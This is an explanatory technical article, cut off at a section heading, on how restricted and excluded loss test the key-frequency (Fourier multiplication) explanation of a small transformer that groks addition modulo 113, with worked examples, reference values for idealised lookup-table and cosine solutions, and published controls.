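# Restricted and Excluded Loss: Testing the Key-Frequency Hypothesis in Grokked Modular Addition

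## The task, the network and the key-frequency hypothesis

Restricted loss and excluded loss are two measurements used to test an explanation of how a small neural network adds numbers. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and its task is addition modulo 113. According to the explanation, the network turns each number into a few waves and combines them by trigonometry to get the answer. Only about five of the 56 possible wave frequencies would matter. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed the explanation and introduced both measurements. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its answers by studying its weights and activations.

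### Modular addition and its loss

Addition modulo 113 gives the remainder when the ordinary sum of two numbers is divided by 113. In *Grokking Modular Addition*, a replication of the analysis, Balcells (2024) gives the example of 70 and 50, whose sum, 120, leaves a remainder of 7. The inputs a and b each run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

The network treats this as a classification problem. For every pair it produces 113 logits, which are raw scores, one for each possible answer c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Cross-entropy loss is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer:

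loss = −ln( exp(logit of the right answer) / sum over all c of exp(logit of c) )

The loss on a set of pairs is the average of the losses on the individual pairs. A network that gives all 113 answers the same probability has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73, which is called the chance loss. A network that puts high probability on wrong answers can have a much higher loss. The main network of Nanda and colleagues finishes with a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on pairs outside its training set, which means it gives the 112 wrong answers a combined probability of about one in four million.

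### Grokking

A network can reach a low loss on its training pairs by memorising them, and these networks appear to do that for a long time. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported that a network can generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They trained small transformers on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. In their most extreme example, they trained on half of the division table. Accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 optimisation steps, but accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and became close to perfect only near a million. They called this late generalisation grokking.

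There is no agreed threshold for how long generalisation must be delayed to count as grokking. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) count a run as grokking when test accuracy passes 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%, an epoch being one pass through the training data. The networks discussed here easily meet that criterion. However, grokking depends on the share of pairs used for training. With a modulus of 113, Nanda and colleagues saw it when they trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, the network generalised immediately, and with 10% or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

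### The main network

Nanda and colleagues' main model is a one-layer transformer. Its input tokens are a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix, W_E, maps each number to a learned vector of 128 entries. Four attention heads then move information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, where the network produces its output. At that position, an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the information. Each neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two more matrices map the neuron activations to the 113 logits. The model has no LayerNorm, a rescaling step found in most transformers, so its computation is easier to follow.

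No nonlinear step separates the last two matrices, so they act as a single matrix, their product W_L. This matrix is called the neuron-logit map and has 113 rows and 512 columns. The skip connection also leads around the MLP to the output, but it contributes little. When Nanda and colleagues set it to zero, accuracy did not change and the loss rose only to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. The logits are therefore well approximated by W_L times the neuron activations.

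They trained the model on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single update on the whole training set. They used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a strong setting that steadily shrinks every weight towards zero. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their networks did not grok on this task.

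The model fits its training pairs early and generalises after around 10,000 epochs. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a replication with nearly the same settings, training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136 and test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017.

### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

Any function of an integer from 0 to 112 can be written as a constant plus a sum of waves that complete a whole number of cycles over that range. The wave of frequency k completes k cycles, so it advances by the angle w_k = 2πk/113 from one integer to the next. Frequencies k and 113 − k give the same waves up to sign, which leaves 56 distinct frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine. A Fourier transform computes how much of each wave a function contains.

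Such waves suit modular arithmetic because each one has the same value at any two numbers with the same remainder modulo 113. For example, 7 and 120 are 113 steps apart, which is exactly k full cycles.

Nanda and colleagues call their proposed algorithm Fourier multiplication. Later work also calls it the Clock, to distinguish it from the rival Pizza algorithm. Fourier multiplication runs as follows for each frequency k that the network uses.

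1. **Encode the inputs as waves.** The embedding supplies two values for each input: the cosine and sine of the angle w_k a for the first, and those of w_k b for the second.
2. **Multiply.** The attention heads and the MLP form the products of a wave in a with a wave in b, such as cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b).
3. **Form the sum terms.** Write α for the angle w_k a and β for the angle w_k b. Subtracting the product of the sines from that of the cosines gives cos α cos β − sin α sin β, which equals cos(w_k(a+b)). Adding the two mixed products gives sin α cos β + cos α sin β, which equals sin(w_k(a+b)). Both results depend on a and b only through their sum.
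4. **Read out against c.** For each possible answer c, W_L weights the sum terms by cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c), which gives
   cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c)
5. **Add over frequencies.** The logit of c is a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over the frequencies in use.

Step 2 is the hard one for a neural network because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which requires a nonlinear part of the network. Step 1 is only a table of values with one row per number, and steps 3 to 5 are linear, so matrices can carry them out.

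In an example with 2 + 3 at frequency 14, each unit corresponds to an angle of about 44.6°. In step 1, 2 becomes the angle 89.2°, with cosine 0.01 and sine 1.00, and 3 becomes 133.8°, with cosine −0.69 and sine 0.72. In step 2, the product of the cosines is −0.01 and the product of the sines is 0.72. The two products of a sine and a cosine are −0.69 and 0.01. Step 3 gives −0.01 − 0.72 = −0.73 for the cosine of the sum and −0.69 + 0.01 = −0.68 for its sine. These are the coordinates of the angle 223°, which is 5 × 44.6°. In step 4, the answer c = 5 has the same coordinates, so its score is (−0.73)² + (−0.68)², which equals 1 up to rounding. The neighbouring answers 4 and 6 score 0.71.

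### Why one frequency is not enough

At frequency 14, the wrong answers that score closest to the right one are those off by 8, not its immediate neighbours. Eight steps of 44.6° come to 356.8°, almost a full turn, so these answers score 0.998. In the example, 13 and 110 nearly tie with 5. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency only reshuffles which wrong answers get which scores, and at every frequency two of them land within 1/113 of a turn of the right one.

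The reshuffling is also the remedy, since an answer that nearly ties at one frequency usually scores badly at another. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with some of the frequencies of their main model. The table works it out for all five, with equal weights:

| Error in c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
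| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.590 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers that remain are off by 16, and they score just over half as much as the right answer. The trained network weights its frequencies unequally, so its exact margins differ.

The wider margin matters because softmax depends on the differences between logits. With one frequency, the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 6,500 to put the correct answer's logit 10 units above the next highest. With five frequencies, a factor of about 4 is enough. Weight decay penalises large factors, which pushes training towards using several frequencies rather than one.

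The algorithm does not, however, fix how many frequencies a network should use. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler two-layer network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23 and found that each neuron settled on one frequency, while the neurons together covered all 11. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared architectures at modulus 97. In its transformer, the five strongest components of the embedding, including the constant, held 98.5% of the energy (the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients). In two networks without attention, the top five held about 75%. Establishing that a transformer relies on only a handful of frequencies therefore requires examining the trained network.

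### How the key frequencies were found

Nanda and colleagues first took a Fourier transform of the embedding W_E across the 113 input numbers and measured the size of each frequency's component over the 128 embedding dimensions. Only six of the 56 frequencies had components of appreciable size. If the embedding had no periodic structure, the sizes would be roughly even across frequencies.

They then did the same for W_L, this time across the 113 possible answers. The undated research notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* explain that this yields two vectors for each frequency, with one entry per neuron. The entries give how strongly each neuron pushes the logits along the cosine and along the sine of that frequency. Only frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 had vectors of appreciable length, and these five are the key frequencies. Rebuilding W_L from their ten vectors alone leaves an error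 below 0.55% of the matrix's overall size. Later parts of the network make little use of the sixth frequency in the embedding.

Balcells found the same five frequencies by analysing the neurons. For each neuron, he identified the frequency that accounts for most of the variation in its activation across all 12,769 pairs. The neurons formed five clusters of 44, 93, 145, 87 and 64, with another 79 that no single frequency describes well. Although his method was different, he almost certainly studied the same trained model as Nanda and colleagues. He worked from a saved training run, and his counts of 44 neurons at frequency 14 and 433 in the five clusters match theirs exactly.

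The particular key frequencies have no special significance. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random seed, and each settled on three or four key frequencies, with the set varying from run to run. The frequencies can differ even when the seed is the same. 575-lab ran one configuration twice, with the same seed and data split, and got four frequencies in one run and five in the other, which it attributes to tiny rounding variations on the graphics processor. The type of solution does recur. Sager and colleagues, working at modulus 31 with networks without attention, report the same Fourier computation under every learning rule they tested that led to grokking. Because the frequencies vary, they have to be identified for each new network before either loss can be computed.

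### Two claims in one hypothesis

The key-frequency hypothesis says that the trained network's performance comes from the key frequencies. It combines two claims that could come apart:

- **Sufficiency:** the key frequencies are enough for the performance. If everything else disappears from the logits except the constant, the network should still answer correctly, with a loss about as low as before.
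- **Necessity:** the performance depends on the key frequencies. If they alone disappear from the logits, the network should lose its ability to answer.

The key frequencies could be sufficient without being necessary. If a network contained both a complete trigonometric solution and a memorised table of the training pairs, the key frequencies would be enough to answer correctly, but the network would still do well on the memorised pairs without them. The key frequencies could also be necessary without being sufficient, if the network needed other frequencies too. Necessity also has a stronger and a weaker reading, since a network could fail when all five key frequencies are removed but still work when any single one is removed.

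The sparse spectrum of W_L shows that the logits vary with the answer c at five frequencies, but not how they vary with the inputs a and b. A lookup table could in principle write its answers through the same ten vectors, so the spectrum alone does not settle either claim. Restricted loss tests sufficiency by keeping only the key-frequency sum terms and the constant, and excluded loss tests necessity by deleting only the key-frequency terms.

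## How the two losses are computed

Restricted loss and excluded loss both start by splitting the logits into waves in a and b, which separates the key-frequency part from the rest. The full procedure has six steps.

1. Run the trained network on all 12,769 pairs and record the 113 logits for each pair.
2. For each answer c, lay out its logits on a 113 × 113 grid, with a along one side and b along the other.
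3. Write each grid as a weighted sum of two-dimensional waves.
4. Keep or delete the chosen waves.
5. Add up the waves that remain, which gives a new set of logits.
6. Compute the cross-entropy loss from the new logits.

The edit changes only the logits, after the network has computed them and before they go into the softmax.

### The logits as waves in a and b

On a single input, the Fourier basis consists of 113 functions: a constant, and a cosine and a sine for each of the 56 frequencies. The two-dimensional basis multiplies each of these functions of a by each of the same functions of b. That gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 functions, as many as there are pairs, so a weighted sum of them can reproduce any grid of logits exactly. They comprise:

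- one constant
- 224 waves in a single input, such as cos(w_k a) or sin(w_k b)
- 12,544 products of a wave in a and a wave in b, most of which mix two different frequencies.

The basis functions are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different functions sums to zero over all input pairs. Deleting one therefore leaves the weights of the others unchanged.

The notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* report that the notebook released with the 2023 paper writes out these products instead of calling PyTorch's built-in two-dimensional Fourier routine. A standard routine would work equally well. It uses complex waves, and the terms needed for frequency k are at positions (k, k) and (113 − k, 113 − k) of its output.

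### From four products to two sum terms

Four of the products have frequency k in both inputs. Write CS for the cosine of w_k a times the sine of w_k b, and CC, SS and SC likewise. The sums and differences of these products are waves in a+b and a−b:

- CC − SS gives cos(w_k(a+b))
- SC + CS gives sin(w_k(a+b))
- CC + SS gives cos(w_k(a−b))
- SC − CS gives sin(w_k(a−b))

Fourier multiplication needs only the two sum terms, but a real network can also contain small difference terms. Nanda and colleagues measured the neuron signal that W_L maps to the cosine of frequency 52. Its largest parts were 60.5 times the product of the cosines and −65.5 times the product of the sines. Together they equal 63.0 cos(w_52(a+b)) − 2.5 cos(w_52(a−b)), so the signal is mostly a sum term with a small difference term.

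The weight of a sum term in the logit of answer c comes from a projection. With P = 113 and the sums running over all pairs, the two coefficients are:

A_k(c) = (2/P²) Σ logit(a,b,c) cos(w_k(a+b))

B_k(c) = (2/P²) Σ logit(a,b,c) sin(w_k(a+b))

The formula multiplies the sum by 2/P² because the squared wave averages one half over the grid. If a logit were exactly 3 cos(w_k(a+b)), the sum would be 3P²/2 and the formula would return 3.

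A simpler way to get the same coefficients is to average the logit over the 113 pairs that share each remainder of a+b, then take a one-dimensional Fourier transform of the 113 averages. The coefficients therefore contain no information about how the logits differ between pairs with the same remainder.

### The two definitions

Let M(c) be the average logit of answer c over all pairs, which is the constant term of its grid. Let S(a,b,c) be the part of the logits made of key-frequency sum terms:

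S(a,b,c) = Σ over key k of [ A_k(c) cos(w_k(a+b)) + B_k(c) sin(w_k(a+b)) ]

The two sets of edited logits are then:

- **Restricted logits:** M(c) + S(a,b,c)
- **Excluded logits:** logit(a,b,c) − S(a,b,c)

In pseudocode:

```
key = [14, 35, 41, 42, 52]
L = logits for all pairs               # indexed by a, b, c
M = mean of L over a and b             # one number per answer c
S = zeros, same shape as L

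for k in key:
    for wave in [cos(w_k*(a+b)), sin(w_k*(a+b))]:
        coef = (2 / 113**2) * sum over a, b of L * wave
        S = S + coef * wave            # coef has one entry per c

restricted_loss = cross_entropy(M + S, on all pairs or test pairs)
excluded_loss   = cross_entropy(L - S, on training pairs)
```

Both measurements go back to a 2022 online write-up by Nanda and Lieberum, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which called restricted loss "trig loss". The function in Balcells's published code is still named trig_loss. The 2023 paper kept the name "excluded loss" but changed how many frequencies the measurement removes.

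Numerical precision matters in the last step because the losses are small. Nanda and Lieberum point out that in 32-bit arithmetic, the standard function cannot return a nonzero loss below 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ for a single pair, and much smaller losses round to zero. The finished network's average loss is about that size, so measuring it accurately requires higher precision. Balcells uses a high-precision version of the cross-entropy function.

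### A worked example with five numbers

Addition modulo 5 is small enough to work through by hand, with 25 input pairs and two frequencies, 1 and 2. Suppose a network gives the right answer a logit of 5 and each wrong answer a logit of 0. Its loss is 0.027, compared with a chance loss of ln 5, or 1.61.

Take the logit of answer 0. It equals 5 on the five pairs whose sum leaves a remainder of 0, such as (1, 4), and 0 on the other 20. The constant is 25/25 = 1. For frequency 1, the wave cos(w_1(a+b)) equals 1 on all five pairs with a nonzero logit, so the coefficient is (2/25) × 25 = 2. The sine coefficient is 0. Frequency 2 gives the same numbers, so the whole grid is:

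logit(a,b,0) = 1 + 2 cos(w_1(a+b)) + 2 cos(w_2(a+b))

If frequency 1 were the only key frequency, the edited logits of answer 0 would be:

| Remainder of a+b | Original logit | Restricted logit | Excluded logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 1.62 | −0.62 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | −0.62 | 1.62 |

The other four answers follow the same pattern, shifted by c. The right answer still has the highest logit in both cases, but its lead is smaller, and both losses are 0.44. If both frequencies count as key, the restricted logits equal the original ones, so the restricted loss stays at 0.027. The excluded logits then all equal 1, so the excluded loss rises to chance level.

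Suppose the network in the example has also memorised the pair (1, 4), so that answer 0 gets a logit of 10 there instead of 5. If both frequencies are key, the restricted logit of answer 0 becomes 6 on all five pairs with remainder 0, which is the average of 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5. The excluded logit is 5.2 at (1, 4) and 0.2 at the other four. Most of the increase from memorisation therefore ends up in the excluded logits, while the restricted logits spread the rest evenly over the five pairs.

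### Ten, 20 or 40 terms

Published descriptions differ on how many terms belong to the key frequencies. In defining restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues keep the constant and "the 20 terms corresponding to" the sum waves at the five key frequencies. In an earlier ablation of the same logits, they keep 40 components. The code in Balcells's replication keeps ten directions. For five frequencies, the three sets are:

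| Kept at each key frequency | Total | Waves that can remain in the logits |
|---|---|---|
| The two sum terms | 10 | Waves in a+b |
| All four products | 20 | Waves in a+b and in a−b |
| All four products and the four single-input waves | 40 | Waves in a+b, in a−b, in a alone and in b alone |

The paper does not list its 40 components, so the last row is an inference. It is consistent with Balcells's code, which arranges each frequency's terms in a three-by-three table of the constant, four single-input waves and four products. Excluding the constant leaves eight terms per frequency, or 40 for all five frequencies.

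The 20 terms can also be read in two ways. There are 20 same-frequency products, which Nanda and colleagues found to be the only components of appreciable size in the logits. In the first reading, each product keeps its own weight, which retains the difference terms as well. In the second, the products are combined in the fixed proportions of the addition formulas, which leaves only ten independent terms. The second reading is more likely, because the definition names only the sum waves and because the replication code builds each sum direction from two products, dividing by √2 to give it unit length. According to Balcells, Nanda wrote most of the code that computes the losses over training.

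The ten-term version is the strictest test of sufficiency because it keeps the fewest terms. A network that passes it can produce its answers from waves in a+b alone. If a network passed only with 20 or 40 terms, its answers might depend on a−b or on one of the inputs separately, which Fourier multiplication does not predict.

Using only the ten sum terms also gives the strictest test of necessity, because excluded loss then deletes the least. If the loss rises when these ten are deleted, the sum terms are responsible, whereas a rise after deleting 40 terms could come from any of the others.

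The choice of terms to keep can change the restricted loss a lot, even when every version passes. On the main network, the loss was 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ with 40 components in the paper and 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ with ten directions in the replication. Two restricted losses are therefore hard to compare unless both reports list the terms kept.

Even the ten-term version places no condition on how its coefficients vary with the answer c. It fits ten coefficients separately for each of the 113 answers, or 1,130 in all. If the network uses Fourier multiplication, A_k(c) should be proportional to cos(w_k c) and B_k(c) to sin(w_k c), with the same constant for both. Nanda and colleagues tested this too, by fitting the logits with a weighted sum of the five functions cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which has only five free coefficients.

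The ten sum directions are waves in the inputs and are different from the ten vectors that make up W_L. The definition of restricted loss does not use those vectors.

### The constant term

M(c) is the same for every input, so it carries no information about which numbers the network is adding. It still affects the loss, because a high average logit raises an answer's probability on every pair. It would have no effect only if it were the same for all 113 answers, since softmax depends on differences between logits.

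Projecting the logits onto the sum terms removes M(c), so the restricted loss calculation has to add it back, a step the replication code calls bias correction. The code switches this step off for excluded loss because subtracting the sum waves, which each average zero over the full grid, leaves M(c) in place. Both losses therefore include this constant.

Other measures leave out the mean logit shared by all inputs. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), for example, removes it when applying the same split to a different task, in which the right answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid of inputs.

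Centring the logits is also the usual first step in measuring how much of their variance the key frequencies explain. Balcells calculates this share for the sum terms, and *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) tracks a similar share for the five key frequencies across 500 saved checkpoints of a network with the same settings. The share of variance measures the size of the key-frequency part, not its effect on the answers. The two losses can distinguish a small remainder that is harmless noise from one that is large enough at a few input pairs to change which answer has the highest logit.

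### Which pairs to score

Excluded loss uses the training pairs because it is meant to separate memorisation from calculation. On pairs the network has memorised, it may still answer correctly without the sum terms. A network that has only memorised already does badly on the test pairs, so deleting the sum terms there would reveal little. Balcells's text describes excluded loss as a loss over the entire dataset, but the accompanying code scores only the training pairs, in line with the paper.

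Balcells computes restricted loss both on all pairs and on the training pairs, while *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* uses test data. The choice of pairs makes almost no difference with the ten-term version. The restricted logits depend on a and b only through their sum, so all 113 pairs with the same remainder have the same loss. On average, about 34 of them are in the training set. The training and test values can differ only because some remainders are slightly more common in one set than in the other.

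Because of the way the restricted logits are built, restricted loss would be nearly equal on the training pairs and the whole dataset for any network, including one that had only memorised its training pairs. In the replication, Balcells found that the two values were the same and took this as a sign that the network uses the sum terms only for the general solution, but the match is not evidence about what the network learned. The comparison would be more informative with 20 or 40 terms, because those logits can differ between pairs with the same sum.

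Both losses use coefficients fitted on the full grid, where the waves are orthogonal, so the choice of pairs affects only the scoring. Nanda and Lieberum acknowledge in a footnote that excluded loss therefore depends partly on the test data, even though it is scored on the training pairs. They suggest that a linear regression on the training logits alone would probably work instead.

### One frequency or all five

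Nanda and Lieberum originally defined excluded loss for one frequency at a time, deleting two of 12,769 directions. Balcells's code does the same and produces five curves, one for each key frequency. The 2023 paper removes all five frequencies together to compute excluded loss, although an appendix also plots the loss for each one separately.

Removing the key frequencies one at a time tests whether the network needs each of them, whereas removing all five at once tests only the weaker claim that it needs them as a group. In the modulo 5 example, deleting one of the two frequencies raised the loss from 0.027 to 0.44, while deleting both raised it to 1.61. A network can therefore depend completely on the key frequencies as a group even if the loss stays modest when one of them is removed.

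Either version requires a list of key frequencies. Each key frequency has two sum directions, so a network with three or four key frequencies has six or eight. When the losses are plotted over training, the list comes from the finished network and stays fixed for every earlier checkpoint.

Nanda and colleagues also describe a version of excluded loss that needs no list of key frequencies. It is the highest single-frequency excluded loss across all 56 frequencies. They report that its curves look broadly similar. However, because each calculation removes only one frequency, this version measures dependence on the most important frequency rather than on the whole group.

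## What the losses should read for known solutions

A restricted loss of 3 or an excluded loss of 10⁻⁶ is hard to interpret without reference values. The values below are calculated from the definitions for three idealised solutions whose logits can be written down exactly: a sum of five cosines, a lookup table of all 12,769 pairs, and a lookup table of only the training pairs. They are not measurements on trained networks.

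The three solutions are comparable only if they have the same loss on the pairs they cover. Giving each cosine a height of 6.8 produces a loss of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, close to the loss of Nanda and colleagues' main model. The two tables reach the same loss if they give the right answer a logit of 20 and every other answer a logit of 0.

| Solution | Loss on the pairs it covers | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
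|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal cosines | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.73 |
| Table of all pairs | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Table of 30% of pairs | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

### Five equal cosines

In a pure Fourier solution with equal weights, the logit of answer c depends only on its error, x = a+b−c. It is proportional to the profile

S(x) = Σ over key k of cos(w_k x)

For the five key frequencies of the main model, the highest values of the profile are:

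| Error x | 0 | ±16 | ±22 | ±33 | ±48 | ±41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(x) | 5 | 2.59 | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.14 | 2.02 |

All other errors score below 2, and the lowest score is −3.77, at ±12.

Restriction changes nothing here, because the logits contain only key-frequency sum terms. Exclusion removes all of these terms and leaves 113 equal logits, so the excluded loss is exactly ln 113 (about 4.73), whatever the amplitude of the cosines. If a trained network's excluded loss is higher than this, its remaining logits must favour wrong answers.

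Deleting one frequency at a time has a much smaller effect. The loss rises to about 0.0002 without frequency 14 and to about 0.01 without frequency 52, with the other three in between. Frequency 52 matters most because it is the only one of the five that contributes negatively to the logit of an answer that is off by 16. Even without it, the right answer still has the highest logit on every pair.

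### A table of every pair

As a function of the error x, the full table is a single spike: 20 at x = 0 and 0 everywhere else. A spike of height 1 has the Fourier series

spike(x) = 1/113 + (2/113) × Σ over k = 1 to 56 of cos(w_k x)

All 56 frequencies in the spike have the same amplitude. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) shows that when a network with periodic weights and random phases is wide enough, its output approaches an equal-weight sum of cosines, which approximates the spike. A table of all pairs and a trigonometric solution that uses every frequency equally therefore have the same logits, so no measurement of the logits can distinguish them.

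The five key frequencies make up 10/113 of the spike's height, or about 9%. Excluding them lowers the right answer's logit from 20 to 18.2, and the loss stays tiny. Restricting the logits to the key frequencies leaves the right answer's logit only 0.85 above those of the answers that are off by 16, which gives a loss of 3.1.

A low excluded loss does not prove memorisation, because a network that did trigonometry at many frequencies would also have one if the list of key frequencies covered only a few of them. A short list could mislead in this way for the network that He and colleagues trained at modulus 23, whose neurons together covered all 11 frequencies.

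### A table of the training pairs

Excluded loss relies on the assumption that deleting a few directions barely affects a memorising solution. Nanda and colleagues expect this because such a solution should be "spread out in the Fourier domain". The partial table is the simplest case for checking the assumption.

For each answer c, about 34 of the 113 pairs that add up to c are in the training set. The logit of c is 20 on those pairs and 0 on all others. Its average over the 113 pairs and every sum-term coefficient are therefore 30% of their values in the full table. Exclusion lowers the right answer's logit on the training pairs by about 2.7%, from 20 to 19.5, and the loss rises only from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁷.

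The assumption therefore holds well enough for excluded loss to work, but the memorised answers are not spread evenly over all the waves in a and b. An even spread would put 0.08% of the variance in the ten deleted directions, but those directions hold 2.7%, about 34 times as much. The answers are spread evenly over the 56 frequencies, but they are weighted towards waves in a+b because they are correct sums.

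This overlap is about 11 times larger when a projection keeps all 56 frequencies instead of only five. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) uses a 56-frequency projection to split a network's logits into a trigonometric part and a memorised remainder. Applied to the partial table, this projection would assign 30% of the height to the trigonometric part, although the table involves no trigonometry. The paper acknowledges that the method probably overestimates the trigonometric circuit and underestimates memorisation, because both solutions raise the same logits on training data.

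### Correct answers without generalisation

Restriction can also make the partial table look as if it generalises. For example, the table gives the answer 7 a logit of 20 on about 34 of the 113 pairs whose sum leaves a remainder of 7, and 0 on the other 79. Projecting onto waves in a+b replaces these values with their average, about 6, on all 113 pairs. Keeping only the constant and five of the 56 frequencies then reduces this average to 0.58. The highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 16, get 0.33. The right answer therefore has the highest restricted logit even on the 79 unseen pairs, where the original logits were all zero.

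This works for almost every remainder. It can fail when the training set contains few pairs for the right answer and many for a competing one, but with a random 30% split, that should affect only about one remainder in 100. Restricted accuracy would then be about 99% on both seen and unseen pairs, while the unedited table is at chance on unseen pairs, with under 1% right. The improvement on unseen pairs comes from the projection, which forces the logits to depend on a and b only through their sum.

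Changing the number of terms does not solve the problem. Fitting only the five functions cos(w_k(a+b−c)) also evens out the differences between answers, which brings restricted accuracy to 100%. Keeping 20 or 40 terms adds some noise that varies by pair, but most answers remain correct.

The loss is a stricter test than the accuracy because it depends on how far the right answer leads the others. The restricted table gives the right answer a probability of only 1.5%, compared with 0.9% for a uniform guess, so its loss is 4.2. That loss depends on the table's height, and would fall to 2.4 if the height were 100 instead of 20. A restricted loss somewhat below chance is therefore weak evidence of a Fourier solution. The evidence is much stronger if the restricted loss is about as low as the network's own training loss, as it is for the five cosines.

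Likewise, high values on the restricted-accuracy curve that Nanda and colleagues plot over training do not by themselves show that the network has begun to generalise.

### Wrong answers on unseen pairs

On pairs it has never seen, a real memorising network usually outputs nonzero logits, which often favour a wrong answer. The simplified model of memorisation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* includes this by giving one wrong answer on each unseen pair the same logit that the right answer has on a training pair. If that logit is 20, the loss on unseen pairs is 20 and the accuracy is zero.

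If these wrong answers are random, averaging removes most of their effect. For each remainder, the 34 training pairs all raise the correct answer's logit, while the wrong logits on the 79 unseen pairs are scattered over 112 answers. After restriction, the wrong answers add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.04 to each logit, and the right answer still leads by about 0.25. Restricted accuracy would stay above 90% and restricted loss near 4.2. A network that gets every unseen pair wrong can therefore have a restricted loss far below its test loss.

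The errors of real networks are probably less random than this. The same paper notes that some memorising solutions give (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. A 30% training set would then cover about 51% of all pairs, and the peak of the restricted logits would rise from about 3% to 5% of the table's height. The network would also answer some unseen pairs correctly just because their mirror image was in the training set. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, guard against this in their transformer experiments by separately reporting accuracy on held-out pairs whose mirror image is not in the training set.

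### Fitting on the training pairs alone

The regression on training logits that Nanda and Lieberum suggested would keep the test pairs out of excluded loss, but it would not fix the problem with restricted accuracy.

The partial table and the full table have identical logits on the training pairs, so a regression on those pairs gives roughly the full table's coefficients, which are more than three times as large as before. Extending the fitted waves to unseen pairs produces the right answers there too. The partial table's restricted loss would fall from 4.2 to about 3.1, so the table would look slightly more like a general solution. Its excluded loss would rise to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is still very low.

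Sager and colleagues ran a fit of this kind on grokked networks at modulus 31, fitting a trigonometric function to the logits on the training pairs. The fitted function classified every held-out pair correctly in all five seeds. The same function fitted to a lookup table of the training pairs would also pass this test, because it depends only on a+b−c. The evidence that the networks generalise is their own accuracy on held-out pairs.

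A better check would be to fit the coefficients on the unseen pairs alone. They would be zero for the partial table and close to zero for a table with random wrong answers. For a network that uses the sum terms, they should be about the same as on the training pairs.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan avoid the problem in another way. They measure how much of the variation in a network's hidden activations depends only on a+b, using all pairs. Because a high share does not guarantee correct predictions, they also fit a new linear readout that predicts the answers from the hidden activations, using only training pairs, and score it on held-out pairs. The readout has to use the network's actual activations on unseen pairs, so it would fail if each hidden neuron responded to a single training pair, because no neuron would then be active. In 20 runs at modulus 31, the new readout first recorded 90%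 held-out accuracy at update 6,500, while the networks themselves reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

Their measure also has a reference value for a known solution, an ideal network whose neurons square their inputs. Even in this network, only 40% of the variation depends on a+b alone, because squaring also produces waves in a−b, 2a and 2b.

### Published controls

The nearest published control for memorisation is a network that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay. It never grokked and, as the partial table predicts, its excluded loss did not rise. This supports the assumption that memorisation is spread over many frequencies. However, they show only one seed and do not plot the network's restricted loss or restricted accuracy, where the partial table is most misleading.

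Random sets of frequencies provide another useful control. A lookup table loses the same height whichever five frequencies are removed, whereas a sparse Fourier solution should depend much more on its key frequencies. Sager and colleagues made this comparison at modulus 31, where there are 15 frequencies. They filtered the first layer's input weights rather than the logits and measured test accuracy. The table gives their results for six frequencies, both for ordinary training and for a modified rule that gives every neuron a learning signal of the same size:

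| Test accuracy after | Ordinary training | Equalised signal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the top 6 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Keeping 6 at random | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Removing the top 6 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Removing 6 at random | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of network depend more on their leading frequencies than on random ones, which a lookup table would not do. The dependence is weaker with the equalised signal, because those networks spread the same computation over more frequencies.

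## What the tests showed on trained networks

On the main network, the key frequencies pass both tests. Keeping only their part of the logits leaves every answer correct, and removing that part raises the loss above chance level. The four retrained networks with the same design give the same result. The results for subtraction and multiplication are less clear, and they show how a test can fail on a network that solves its task.

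### Keeping only the key frequencies

Nanda and colleagues reduced the main network's logits to the key frequencies in two ways, and Balcells did it in a third:

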